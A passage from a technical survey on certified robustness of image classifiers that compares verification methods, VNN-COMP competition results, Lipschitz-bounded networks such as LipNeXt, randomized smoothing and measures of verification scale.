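| FastLip (Lipschitz) | lw² | 12 / 27 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 24 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| RecurJac (Lipschitz) | lw² | 14 / 27 | 2 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Operator-norm Lipschitz bound | lw² | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| *Accuracy on unaltered images* | | 33 / 31 | 37 / 30 | 26 / 39 | 44 / 46 | 53 / 48 | 52 / 46 | 66 / 46 |
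| *Accuracy under attack* | | 22 / 28 | 23 / 26 | 19 / 34 | 34 / 34 | 33 / 39 | 36 / 40 | 41 / 31 |

On the smallest network with certified training, 12 of the 17 methods certified 27% of the images, one point below the limit set by the attack. These included IBP, which has the lowest time complexity in the table, and the mixed-integer solver, which has the highest. The training had made the problem so easy that the extra computation didn't certify any more images.

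On the largest design, only IBP, CROWN-IBP and WK certified any images, and only after certified training. No method certified any images for the version trained against attacks. That version still classified 41% of images correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 41%.

A method can certify 0% because it is too slow or because its bounds are too loose. IBP's 0% on Conv-D without certified training must be due to loose bounds. The two versions of Conv-D differ only in their weights, so IBP needs the same number of steps on both, and it finished in time on the version with certified training, where it certified 28%.

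Linear programming certified none of the images on Conv-A after certified training, probably because it reached the time limit. Given the same bounds on the hidden neurons, it is at least as tight as CROWN, which certified 33% of them.

The operator-norm bound has the same complexity as IBP but certified nothing on any network, including the one with 50 neurons. The test did not suit the method, which naturally gives an ℓ2 radius, because covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The certified training was also designed for IBP and CROWN, and did nothing specific to keep the Lipschitz constant small. Still, a user comparing the two methods by complexity alone would have had no reason to prefer IBP.

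Even two nearly identical methods can get different scores. CROWN and DeepPoly use the same kind of bound but choose the slope of its lower edge slightly differently. They tied on six of the seven designs, but on Conv-C after certified training, DeepPoly certified 7% and CROWN certified none. A difference in implementation speed may explain this gap just as well as the difference in slopes.

The complete methods look worse here than in the estimate that they can verify networks of 100,000 neurons within minutes. That estimate relies on α,β-CROWN, a later branch-and-bound tool that is not among these 17 methods. AI², from 2018, has the same time complexity formula as α,β-CROWN, so comparing their formulas would not have shown the progress between them.

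### What complexity predicts better than a dataset

Researchers can use time complexity to predict how long a method would take on a network nobody has tried, while a dataset score only records what has already been done. Dathathri and colleagues report that standard semidefinite solvers took about 25 minutes per problem on networks with roughly 1,000 neurons. Since the time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, a network with ten times as many would take a million times as long, or almost 48 years per problem.

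The predictions for polynomials of lower degree are less exact but have the right order of magnitude. Going from six layers of 100 neurons to nine layers of 200 multiplies lw³ by 12. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, DeepPoly's average time on MNIST rose from 0.7 to 5.6 seconds, a factor of 8. Linear programming took 56 times as long on the larger network, which fits a polynomial that grows faster than lw³.

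Time complexity also leaves out the computer, since the number of steps is the same on any hardware. The 28 hours of linear programming for one MNIST image could shrink to about two minutes on a cluster of 1,000 machines, because the programs for neurons in the same layer can run at the same time. A laboratory with such a cluster might report results on a dataset that others using the same method could not.

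Dataset scores come from networks that researchers chose and often trained to suit the method. Someone who needs to verify an existing network may not be able to retrain it. Under the exponential formula, verifying such a network could take far longer than the published results suggest, even if it is small. Salman and colleagues tested an ordinary MNIST network with only 200 hidden neurons. At a radius of 0.05, an exact solver could not determine whether the network was robust on two in five images within an hour per image.

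## How do the main families of methods rank now?

Since Li and colleagues scored the families in 2022, Lipschitz-bounded networks have moved up from Tiny ImageNet to ImageNet, though only in the ℓ2 norm. Complete verification has probably moved up from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, but this depends on a radius that the main source does not state. Linear relaxations are still at Tiny ImageNet. Randomized smoothing was already at ImageNet, the top of the scale, and now shares that score with Lipschitz-bounded networks, though the two families' certificates have little in common.

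### Complete verification

The best evidence on complete methods comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which research teams run their verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes the latest round, but the figures below come from the previous one, reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

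Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier can prove the property, produce a counterexample or fail to decide. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The time limits within a set of problems can total at most six hours. Teams choose from rented computers that cost the same, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran on one with a single 24 GB graphics card.

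The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the 25 sets.

| Problem set | Inputs | Network parameters | Problems | Certified | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 |
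| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The ACAS problems are now easy to solve. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

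The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks show the most progress. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes. The networks have 17 or 19 convolutional layers, and the largest is almost a standard ResNet-18. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets, used CROWN during training to make the networks easier to certify. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 71 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems undecided but only 25 of the Tiny ImageNet problems, even though Tiny ImageNet images have three times as many inputs.

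The 137 certified problems do not amount to a certified accuracy of 68.5%, because the team removed images that CROWN could certify on its own, which made the set harder, and kept some with known adversarial examples as a check on the tools. A full Tiny ImageNet image has 12,288 values, but Kaulen and colleagues list an input dimension of 9,408, which matches a 56 × 56 crop.

They do not give the perturbation radius for either set and refer readers to the 2022 competition report for details. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, uses an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. If the competition used the same radius, complete verification now qualifies for Tiny ImageNet at exactly the minimum radius required.

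The radius is clear for the vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. The competition tested two on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, and α,β-CROWN certified 125 of the 200 images. The α,β-CROWN team made the networks very small, with two or three layers, because transformers are hard to verify, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The team also again removed the images that a simpler method could certify. The result doesn't raise the score because it is on CIFAR-10, but it extends the family to a kind of network that the survey's complete methods mostly didn't cover.

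### Solved does not mean certified

The competition counts a counterexample as a solution, so a tool can solve a high percentage of problems without certifying any. The Collins Aerospace set has by far the largest inputs, about eight times the size of an ImageNet photograph. Two tools solved all six of its problems, but only by finding counterexamples. On traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of 45 problems. Finding one counterexample is much easier than proving that none exists, and neither result counts toward the largest-dataset criterion.

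Some of the claimed proofs were wrong. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV claimed to prove 190 of the 200 properties, almost twice as many as α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, and at least 19 of those must be properties NNV claimed to prove.

NNV's penalties for this depended on how the organisers handled rounding. A network can give slightly different outputs for the same input on different hardware, so a counterexample that breaks a property on one computer may narrowly satisfy it on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice. NNV came first on CIFAR-100, with no penalties, when a counterexample had to break the property exactly on the organisers' computer, but it came last, with 19 penalties, when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. One of NNV's modes uses statistical sampling and gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the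 false proofs.

Another set, SoundnessBench, tests for such errors directly. It includes 50 problems that each have a hidden counterexample, so a correct tool can't prove any of them. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported 12 false proofs and CORA reported 18, so the reliability of a deterministic method also depends on the program that runs it.

### An ImageNet network with no stated radius

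The VGG-16 result looks like a large jump for complete verification. VGG-16 classifies full-sized ImageNet photographs and has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems, while nnenum certified 14 and PyRAT certified 13.

Some of the problems let an attacker change only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 values in the image. When only a few values can change, the region around the photograph has only a few dimensions, however large the image is. Changing a single colour pixel gives a region with three dimensions, fewer than the number of inputs to an ACAS network.

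The problems that involve every value have the full dimension, and α,β-CROWN settled those too, but Kaulen and colleagues give no radius for them. A verifier can certify almost any correctly classified photograph if the radius is small enough, so the result can't count for ImageNet unless the radius is known to be at least 1/255. It does show that these tools can load and analyse a network of this size, which was once an obstacle.

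### Linear relaxations and certified training

Under this criterion, the largest inputs certified with linear relaxations are still those of Tiny ImageNet, and the evidence is still at the minimum radius. *CTBENCH* tests certified training at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. If the minimum radius were slightly higher, the Tiny ImageNet results would not count and the family would fall back to CIFAR-10.

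Progress at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, has been slow. One of the stronger methods is TAPS, which trains the early layers with IBP bounds and the later ones on adversarial examples. It certified 34.9% of images, with a clean accuracy of 49.8%, averaged over three training runs. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, plain IBP certified between 25% and 38% on networks with certified training. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different networks and the benchmark used only 100 test images, which gives each of its figures a standard error of about five percentage points, but there is no sign of a large gain.

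Some of the apparent progress comes from better tuning. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, earlier papers reported a certified accuracy of 93.1% for IBP. *CTBENCH* reached 93.8% with the same method and raised clean accuracy from 97.7% to 98.6%. A new method can therefore seem better than IBP partly because the IBP baseline was poorly tuned.

Certified training on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels can't raise the family's score, because the reduced images have the same input dimension as Tiny ImageNet's. A paper that describes such a result as "certified on ImageNet" is correct about the source of the photographs, but their input dimension is about one-twelfth of what a reader would expect.

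### How Lipschitz-bounded networks reached ImageNet

In 2022, Lipschitz methods reached only Tiny ImageNet. Their networks were small, usually with no more than 32 million parameters, and larger ones soon stopped improving. The first strong ImageNet results came from LiResNet, which Kai Hu, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023.

LiResNet changes the residual block, the part that makes very deep networks trainable. An ordinary residual block takes a list of values x and returns x + g(x), where g contains at least one non-linear step. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the only simple bound for the whole block is 1 + L. With L = 0.5, each block could stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, and ten blocks by a factor of about 58. A certified radius based on that bound would be about 58 times smaller than the margin, even if the network barely stretched distances.

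LiResNet removes the non-linear step from g and puts it after the block. The block then returns x + Wx = (I + W)x, where W is a matrix and I is the identity matrix. This is a single linear map, so a program can compute its true stretching factor. For example, if W halves every value and flips its sign, I + W halves distances, while the simple bound is still 1.5. During training, the program estimates each block's factor by repeated multiplication and adds a penalty based on the product of all the factors. A new loss function also pushes the true class away from all the wrong classes at once, which helps when there are a thousand.

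*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that the 51-million-parameter version of LiResNet certifies 35.0% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The certificate is deterministic and needs only one run of the network.

### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues argue that the next obstacle was the computation needed to keep layers from stretching distances. The ideal layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects inputs without changing the distances between them. A network built from such layers has a tight Lipschitz bound of 1 at any depth. But an ordinary training step changes the matrix slightly, so it is no longer orthogonal. Earlier methods avoided this by training an unrestricted matrix and converting it into an orthogonal one at every step, which takes much more computation.

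LipNeXt instead makes every training step a small rotation. Multiplying an orthogonal matrix by a rotation gives another orthogonal matrix, so no conversion is needed. The exact rotation is the exponential of a matrix A, which is slow to compute. Because training steps in large networks are small, LipNeXt usually replaces it with the first few terms of a series:

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2

For a two-dimensional rotation by a small angle θ, the approximation multiplies lengths by √(1 + θ⁴/4) instead of exactly 1. When θ = 0.03, the error is about one part in ten million. The program adds further terms for larger steps and uses the exact exponential for the largest. Small errors would still build up over many thousands of steps, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data.

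The network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. Convolutions normally do this. But Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts, moving a quarter of its channels by one position, split equally among four directions. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

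These changes let them train networks with one and two billion parameters. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. BRONet is a 2025 network that also uses orthogonal layers. "Generated data" means extra training images made by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
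| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt beats earlier work by 3 percentage points at a radius of 36/255, which holds if neither network uses generated data. LipNeXt beats the best version of BRONet by only half a point, and it has about 23 times as many parameters. The gain is clearer at a radius of 1, where certified accuracy rose from 14.2% to 22.4%, but that comparison includes only one earlier network, the small LiResNet. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so no single network achieves both results.

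A smaller experiment separates the effect of the number of classes from that of input dimension. To save computation, some networks were trained on only 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At a radius of 1, the one-billion-parameter design certified 30.0% of images with 400 classes and 21.1% with all 1,000. The largest-dataset criterion would score both results the same.

### What 36/255 means on ImageNet

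An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is well above the minimum in the published criterion, so Lipschitz-bounded networks now count as certifying ImageNet. For 224 × 224 photographs, however, that radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.09/255, less than a tenth of a brightness step. An ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees 0.66/255, and a full step would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.52.

LipNeXt's results on smaller images show what the family would score if the minimum applied in ℓ∞.

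| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius it guarantees | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 1.30/255 | 58.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 108/255 | 0.97/255 | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.66/255 | 22.4% |

The first two results come from networks with 256 million parameters, trained without generated data. The Tiny ImageNet radius of 108/255 is less than 3% below the required minimum of about 111/255. Certified accuracy fell from 25.9% at 72/255 to 18.0% at 108/255, so it should be roughly 17% at the minimum. The family would therefore keep its old score, Tiny ImageNet, under the ℓ∞ reading.

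At a fixed ℓ2 radius, larger images are not always harder to certify. At 36/255, LipNeXt certified 35.0% of images on Tiny ImageNet and 41.2% on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has more classes. The ImageNet network was about eight times larger and trained on about thirteen times as many images, which probably explains much of the difference. On CIFAR-10, larger LipNeXt networks classified more unaltered images correctly but had lower certified accuracy until Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data.

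### Smoothing with diffusion models

Cohen and colleagues trained their smoothed classifiers on noisy images. The main advance in randomized smoothing since then has been to remove the noise with an image-generating diffusion model before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) introduced this approach, called diffusion denoised smoothing.

*Beyond Classification* (2025), which tests the approach on tasks other than classification, describes it in three steps: the program adds Gaussian noise to a copy of the image, a diffusion model estimates the clean image, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The program repeats these steps for thousands of copies and takes the vote as before.

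The noisy image has to match what the diffusion model saw during training. Diffusion models train on mixtures of the form

√α × image + √(1 − α) × noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and α sets the proportions. Smoothing produces the image plus σ times the noise. Multiplying this by √α gives the right amount of image, and the noise also matches if √α × σ = √(1 − α), or

α = 1/(1 + σ²)

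A noise level of σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale gives α = 0.8. The program then runs the model at the training step with that α. One diffusion model covers every noise level, whereas earlier teams usually trained networks for only three.

The certificate does not change, because the diffusion model and the ordinary classifier together count as one classifier. Neither part needs special training, and a bad denoiser only reduces the certified radius.

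*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* reports state-of-the-art certified ℓ2 robustness on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, it used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a 305-million-parameter classifier that is 88.6% accurate on unaltered images. A year later, *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) still treated this method as the best available and tried to improve it, using a classifier that is 85.2% accurate on ImageNet. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the denoiser.

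### Fewer samples and larger images

Running a diffusion model on every copy takes so much computation that *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* used 10,000 copies per ImageNet photograph, a tenth as many as Cohen and colleagues. At the same 0.1% chance of error, using fewer copies lowers the largest radius that can be certified from about 3.8σ to 3.2σ.

At σ = 0.5, the largest ℓ2 radius that can be certified is 1.60, just above the 1.52 that an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires. A photograph can therefore be certified at that ℓ∞ radius only if the model assigns at most two of its 10,000 noisy copies to another class.

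Image size also matters, because papers that all report results "on ImageNet" can differ by 31% in input dimension. The diffusion model used in all three papers works on images of 256 × 256 pixels, which have 196,608 values. If the program adds noise at that size, an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and no photograph can be certified at that radius with σ = 0.5.

Randomized smoothing takes much more computation per image than LipNeXt, which certifies an image with a single run of a two-billion-parameter network. Without a diffusion model, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to process 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph. Smoothing with a diffusion model requires 10,000 runs per photograph of that model and a classifier, which together have 857 million parameters. Hu and colleagues point out that most smoothing papers test at most 1,000 images because of this computation.

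### Can "ImageNet" still separate the leaders?

Smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks now have the same score under the published criterion, but smoothing certifies a far larger share of images. In 2019, Salman and colleagues used smoothing to certify 38% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, before anyone used diffusion models for certification. Seven years later, the Lipschitz-bounded network LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1.

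The score leaves out two advantages LipNeXt has over smoothing. Its certificates carry no statistical error, while smoothing may wrongly certify up to one image in a thousand, a rate Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable for security-critical uses. LipNeXt also certifies a photograph in about the time it takes to classify it, so a camera system could check every frame, which smoothing is currently too slow to do.

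Stating the norm would separate smoothing from Lipschitz-bounded networks. If the minimum radius of 1/255 applies in ℓ∞, smoothing stays at ImageNet and Lipschitz-bounded networks drop back to Tiny ImageNet, alongside linear relaxations and, probably, complete verification.

The final table compares the scores in the survey with the present ones. For three families, the 2022 score is carried over.

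| Family | Score in 2022 | Score now | Main result behind the present score | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete methods | MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, if the radius was at least 1/255 | α,β-CROWN certified 137 of 200 selected images (56 × 56) in ℓ∞ | deterministic |
| Linear relaxations with certified training | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet | *CTBENCH* tests 64 × 64 images at ℓ∞ 1/255 | deterministic |
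| Multi-neuron relaxations | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | carried over; α,β-CROWN now includes related constraints | deterministic |
| Semidefinite programming | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | carried over | deterministic |
| Curvature bounds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | carried over | deterministic |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet in ℓ2, Tiny ImageNet in ℓ∞ | LipNeXt certified 41.2% of ImageNet at ℓ2 36/255 and 22.4% at ℓ2 1 | deterministic |
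| Randomized smoothing | ImageNet | ImageNet in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Salman and colleagues certified 38% at ℓ2 1.5, close to ℓ∞ 1/255 | probabilistic |

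## Which other measures of scale are used, and what does each add?

Very different methods can tie on the largest-dataset criterion, as randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks do. Researchers also describe scale by network size, the number of neurons whose state a verifier can't determine, running time and memory, the share of problems solved within a time limit, average certified radius, and certified accuracy. Each can produce a different ranking of methods.

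### Neurons and parameters

A neuron count is the number of values a network computes between its input and its output. A parameter count is the number of weights and biases the network learned in training. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that the best robustness verifiers scale to networks of more than a million neurons.

A network's neuron and parameter counts can differ widely because a convolution reuses its weights at every position in the image. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) lists 558,000 neurons for a ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives 11.2 million parameters for its ResNet18, and almost 37 million neurons but only 25.6 million parameters for a ResNet50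 on ImageNet. If the two ResNet18s have the same design, the ResNet50 has 66 times as many neurons but only 2.3 times as many parameters. A verifier that bounds every neuron would then have 66 times as many to bound.

Network size can show progress that a dataset score does not. Müller and colleagues' verifier, GPUPoly, runs on a graphics card and computes the same linear bounds as DeepPoly. It certified images on a 34-layer network with 967,000 neurons, near the top of the range that the survey by Li, Xie and Li gave for ImageNet networks in 2020. Because the images came from CIFAR-10, GPUPoly gets the same dataset score as a method tested on CIFAR-10 with a 50-neuron network.

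A larger network is not always harder to verify. Müller and colleagues report a median verification time of 9.06 milliseconds on MNIST for a network with 3,010 neurons at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A network with 48,000 neurons took 0.54 milliseconds at a radius almost ten times as large, because it had undergone certified training.

### Veriphi and its 105.8 million parameters

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, make a much larger claim based on parameter count. Their tool attacks each example first and, if the attack fails, tries to certify it with bounds from the α,β-CROWN family. They report scaling from networks of 191,000 parameters to one of 105.8 million, about 550 times as many.

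The small networks classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The large one plans the transport of jigs, which hold aircraft parts, for Airbus's Beluga cargo planes. Deshmukh and colleagues tested the large network on ten planning problems at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. The tool certified four and found counterexamples for the other six, averaging 2.6 seconds per problem.

This is some evidence that the tool can run on a network of that size, but four proofs in ten problems give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 12% to 74%. The radius is also hard to interpret. Deshmukh and colleagues call it a 5% change in the problem's parameters, but 0.05 is 5% of an input only if that input equals 1. The network produces 8,210 scores, ten for each of 821 jigs, while the paper's certification rule covers a single correct class, so a reader can't tell whether a proof covers all 821 decisions.

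The paper gives an input dimension of 23,840, but 821 jigs with 29 features each make 23,809. It also gives a peak memory use of 380 MB, but 105.8 million weights take up 423 MB in standard 32-bit precision. Lower precision would explain the memory figure, but the paper doesn't mention it.

The results on small networks also raise doubts. On MNIST, the share of images certified for the IBP-trained network rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 77% at 0.06. The true share can't rise with the radius, because a proof at 0.06 also covers every alteration of up to 0.01. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses this relationship to link verification queries at different radii. Deshmukh and colleagues drew 512 random images per radius, and this sampling could shift the figures by a few percentage points but not by 59. Either the tool missed many easy proofs at 0.01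 or some results at larger radii are wrong.

On CIFAR-10, Deshmukh and colleagues report a headline figure of 94% at a radius of 0.001, a quarter of a brightness step. At 0.004, just above the 1/255 minimum, the figure is 80%. If that were certified accuracy, the network would have to classify at least 80% of unaltered images correctly. In the survey's benchmark, networks trained against attacks classified between 26% and 66% of unaltered images correctly. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report clean accuracy, so they may have counted only images that the network already classified correctly.

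They also found that IBP training certified only 1% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.006. They suggest the larger input dimension as a cause but acknowledge that the images are also more complex. Dimension alone can't be the reason, because IBP did far better on CIFAR-10 at a larger radius in the survey's benchmark.

### Undecided neurons

A neuron is undecided when the verifier's bounds allow its input to be either positive or negative. In the two-input network from the first section, at the example (0.5, 0.3), neither neuron is undecided up to a radius of 0.1, one is between 0.1 and 0.4, and both are beyond 0.4. The number of cases therefore grows from one to four, even though the dataset and the network stay the same.

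GPUPoly uses this distinction to save work. It first computes quick interval bounds, then skips further analysis of neurons that those bounds already decide. Müller and colleagues explain that networks with certified training have relatively few undecided neurons. They report times rather than counts of undecided neurons, but their results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images clearly show the effect.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ℓ∞ radius | Correctly classified | Certified | Median time |
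|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | against attacks | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | against attacks | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | certified | 8/255 | 371 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | certified | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | certified | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

GPUPoly took about 23,500 times as long on a ResNet18 trained against attacks as on one with certified training, even though the radius was 16 times smaller for the network trained against attacks.

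The number of undecided neurons depends on the verifier as well as the network. For example, IBP leaves some neurons undecided that tighter linear bounds would settle. Undecided neurons also differ in importance. Some barely affect the margin, and a verifier may never need to split them.

### Running time and memory as size grows

A scaling curve shows how time and memory grow as the network or the image gets larger and everything else stays fixed. The experiment with enlarged MNIST digits came close to this for image size. For network size, the GPUPoly results give very different curves for two training methods. With certified training, the largest network had 3.1 times as many neurons as the smallest, and its median time was 8.6 times as long. With training against attacks, a network with 1.8 times as many neurons took 34 times as long.

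Single timings are even harder to interpret. Li, Sun and colleagues state that GPUPoly takes 1,021 seconds on average to verify a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 on an Nvidia V100 graphics card. The figure is at least five years old, and they don't give the radius or the kind of training. Müller and colleagues also ran GPUPoly on a V100, with the same dataset and type of network, and reported median times of 397 seconds and 16.9 milliseconds. The largest of these three figures is about 60,000 times the smallest.

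Li, Sun and colleagues cite an earlier version of the GPUPoly paper, which may explain part of the gap between 1,021 and 397 seconds. Comparing an average with a median probably doesn't contribute to the gap, because times for the networks trained against attacks were roughly normally distributed. But for networks given certified training, a few images took orders of magnitude longer than the median, so the average was higher than the median of 16.9 milliseconds.

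Running time also depends on programming and hardware. On a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, DeepPoly took a median of 309 seconds on an ordinary processor, and GPUPoly took 4.54 milliseconds to compute equally tight bounds. A graphics-card version of CROWN, whose bounds are equally tight, ran out of memory on most of the networks that Müller and colleagues tested.

Running times can be compared only between tools that give comparable guarantees. Li, Sun and colleagues' tool, DeepPAC, analysed ImageNet photographs at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 in under 30 minutes each. It samples points in the ball and fits a linear model to the network's scores. Its guarantee covers all but a small fraction of the ball, and adversarial examples may lie in the rest. An older statistical tool, PROVERO, often judged MNIST images robust at radii above 100/255, although an ordinary attack found adversarial examples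 at smaller radii. Neither tool provides certification in the sense used here, so their ImageNet results don't count under the largest-dataset criterion.

### Share of problems solved within a time limit

Competitions such as VNN-COMP count how many problems a tool solves within a time limit. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the resulting rankings hold across datasets, radii and measures. They ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 networks, with 100 images per network and a limit of one hour per problem. Their main ℓ∞ radius was 0.012, or about three brightness steps of 1/255 each, which they chose partly because it exceeds a single step.

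The table shows how many of 2,500 problems each tool solved per dataset on ReLU networks without pooling layers.

| Tool | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | processor | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | processor | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | processor | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | processor | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | processor | 358 | 307 |
| β-CROWN | graphics card | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | graphics card | 2,103 | 1,639 |
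| BaDNB | graphics card | 1,188 | 2,332 |

Of the five tools that run on a CPU, Neurify ranked fourth on MNIST but first on CIFAR-10. Among the tools that use a GPU, BaDNB ranked last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10.

The ranking of tools also changed with the measure. König and colleagues computed each tool's marginal contribution, the number of problems that only it solved. Among the GPU-based tools, β-CROWN solved the most MNIST problems but almost none that the other two missed, while MN-BaB accounted for 69% of the combined marginal contribution. The ranking changed with the radius too. On MNIST, Marabou did much worse than most other CPU-based tools at small radii but matched or beat them at the largest ones, up to 0.04.

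As in VNN-COMP, a counterexample counts as a solution. At least one graphics-card tool solved 95% of the CIFAR-10 problems and 92% of the MNIST problems. But on CIFAR-10, 2,262 of the 2,364 solutions were counterexamples and 102 were proofs, while on MNIST, 2,180 of the 2,308 solutions were proofs.

A tool may solve a low share of problems for reasons that have little to do with its underlying method. On CIFAR-10, every processor-based tool failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 problems because of unsupported networks or other software errors. With a 3 GB memory limit, nnenum ran out of memory on another 1,024. On MNIST, a larger memory limit did not help nnenum much, because most of the memory failures became timeouts.

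### Average certified radius

The average certified radius is the mean of the radii certified over a test set, counting misclassified images as zero. Unlike a dataset score or certified accuracy at one radius, it reflects how far certification extends beyond a chosen threshold. Researchers use it mostly for randomized smoothing. For one network at a noise level of σ = 0.5, *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) reports averages of 1.107 and 0.786 on two parts of a test set.

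Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on 10% of them. It gives every noisy copy of an image the same label, so with 100,000 samples it certifies each cat image at a radius of about 3.8σ. Misclassified images count as zero, so the average is 0.38σ, or 1.14 at σ = 3.

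Sun and colleagues also proved that the average certified radius is extremely sensitive to gains on easy images. This follows from the smoothing formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p). At σ = 0.5, raising an easy image's vote share p from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38 to its radius, while raising a hard image's share from 50% to 60% adds only 0.13. They reached the best average on CIFAR-10 with training strategies that included discarding hard images. Using more noisy copies can also raise the average, mainly by enlarging the radii of images whose votes are almost unanimous.

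They suggest reporting the distribution of p across images instead. Bosman, Berger and colleagues similarly use the distribution of the largest radius at which each image is robust. Finding these radii with a complete verifier takes a lot of computation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* found them for 1,000 MNIST images to a precision of 0.001, with a search that repeatedly calls the verifier. Halving the range between 0 and 0.128 until it is 0.001 wide takes seven calls per image.

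### Certified accuracy at a fixed radius

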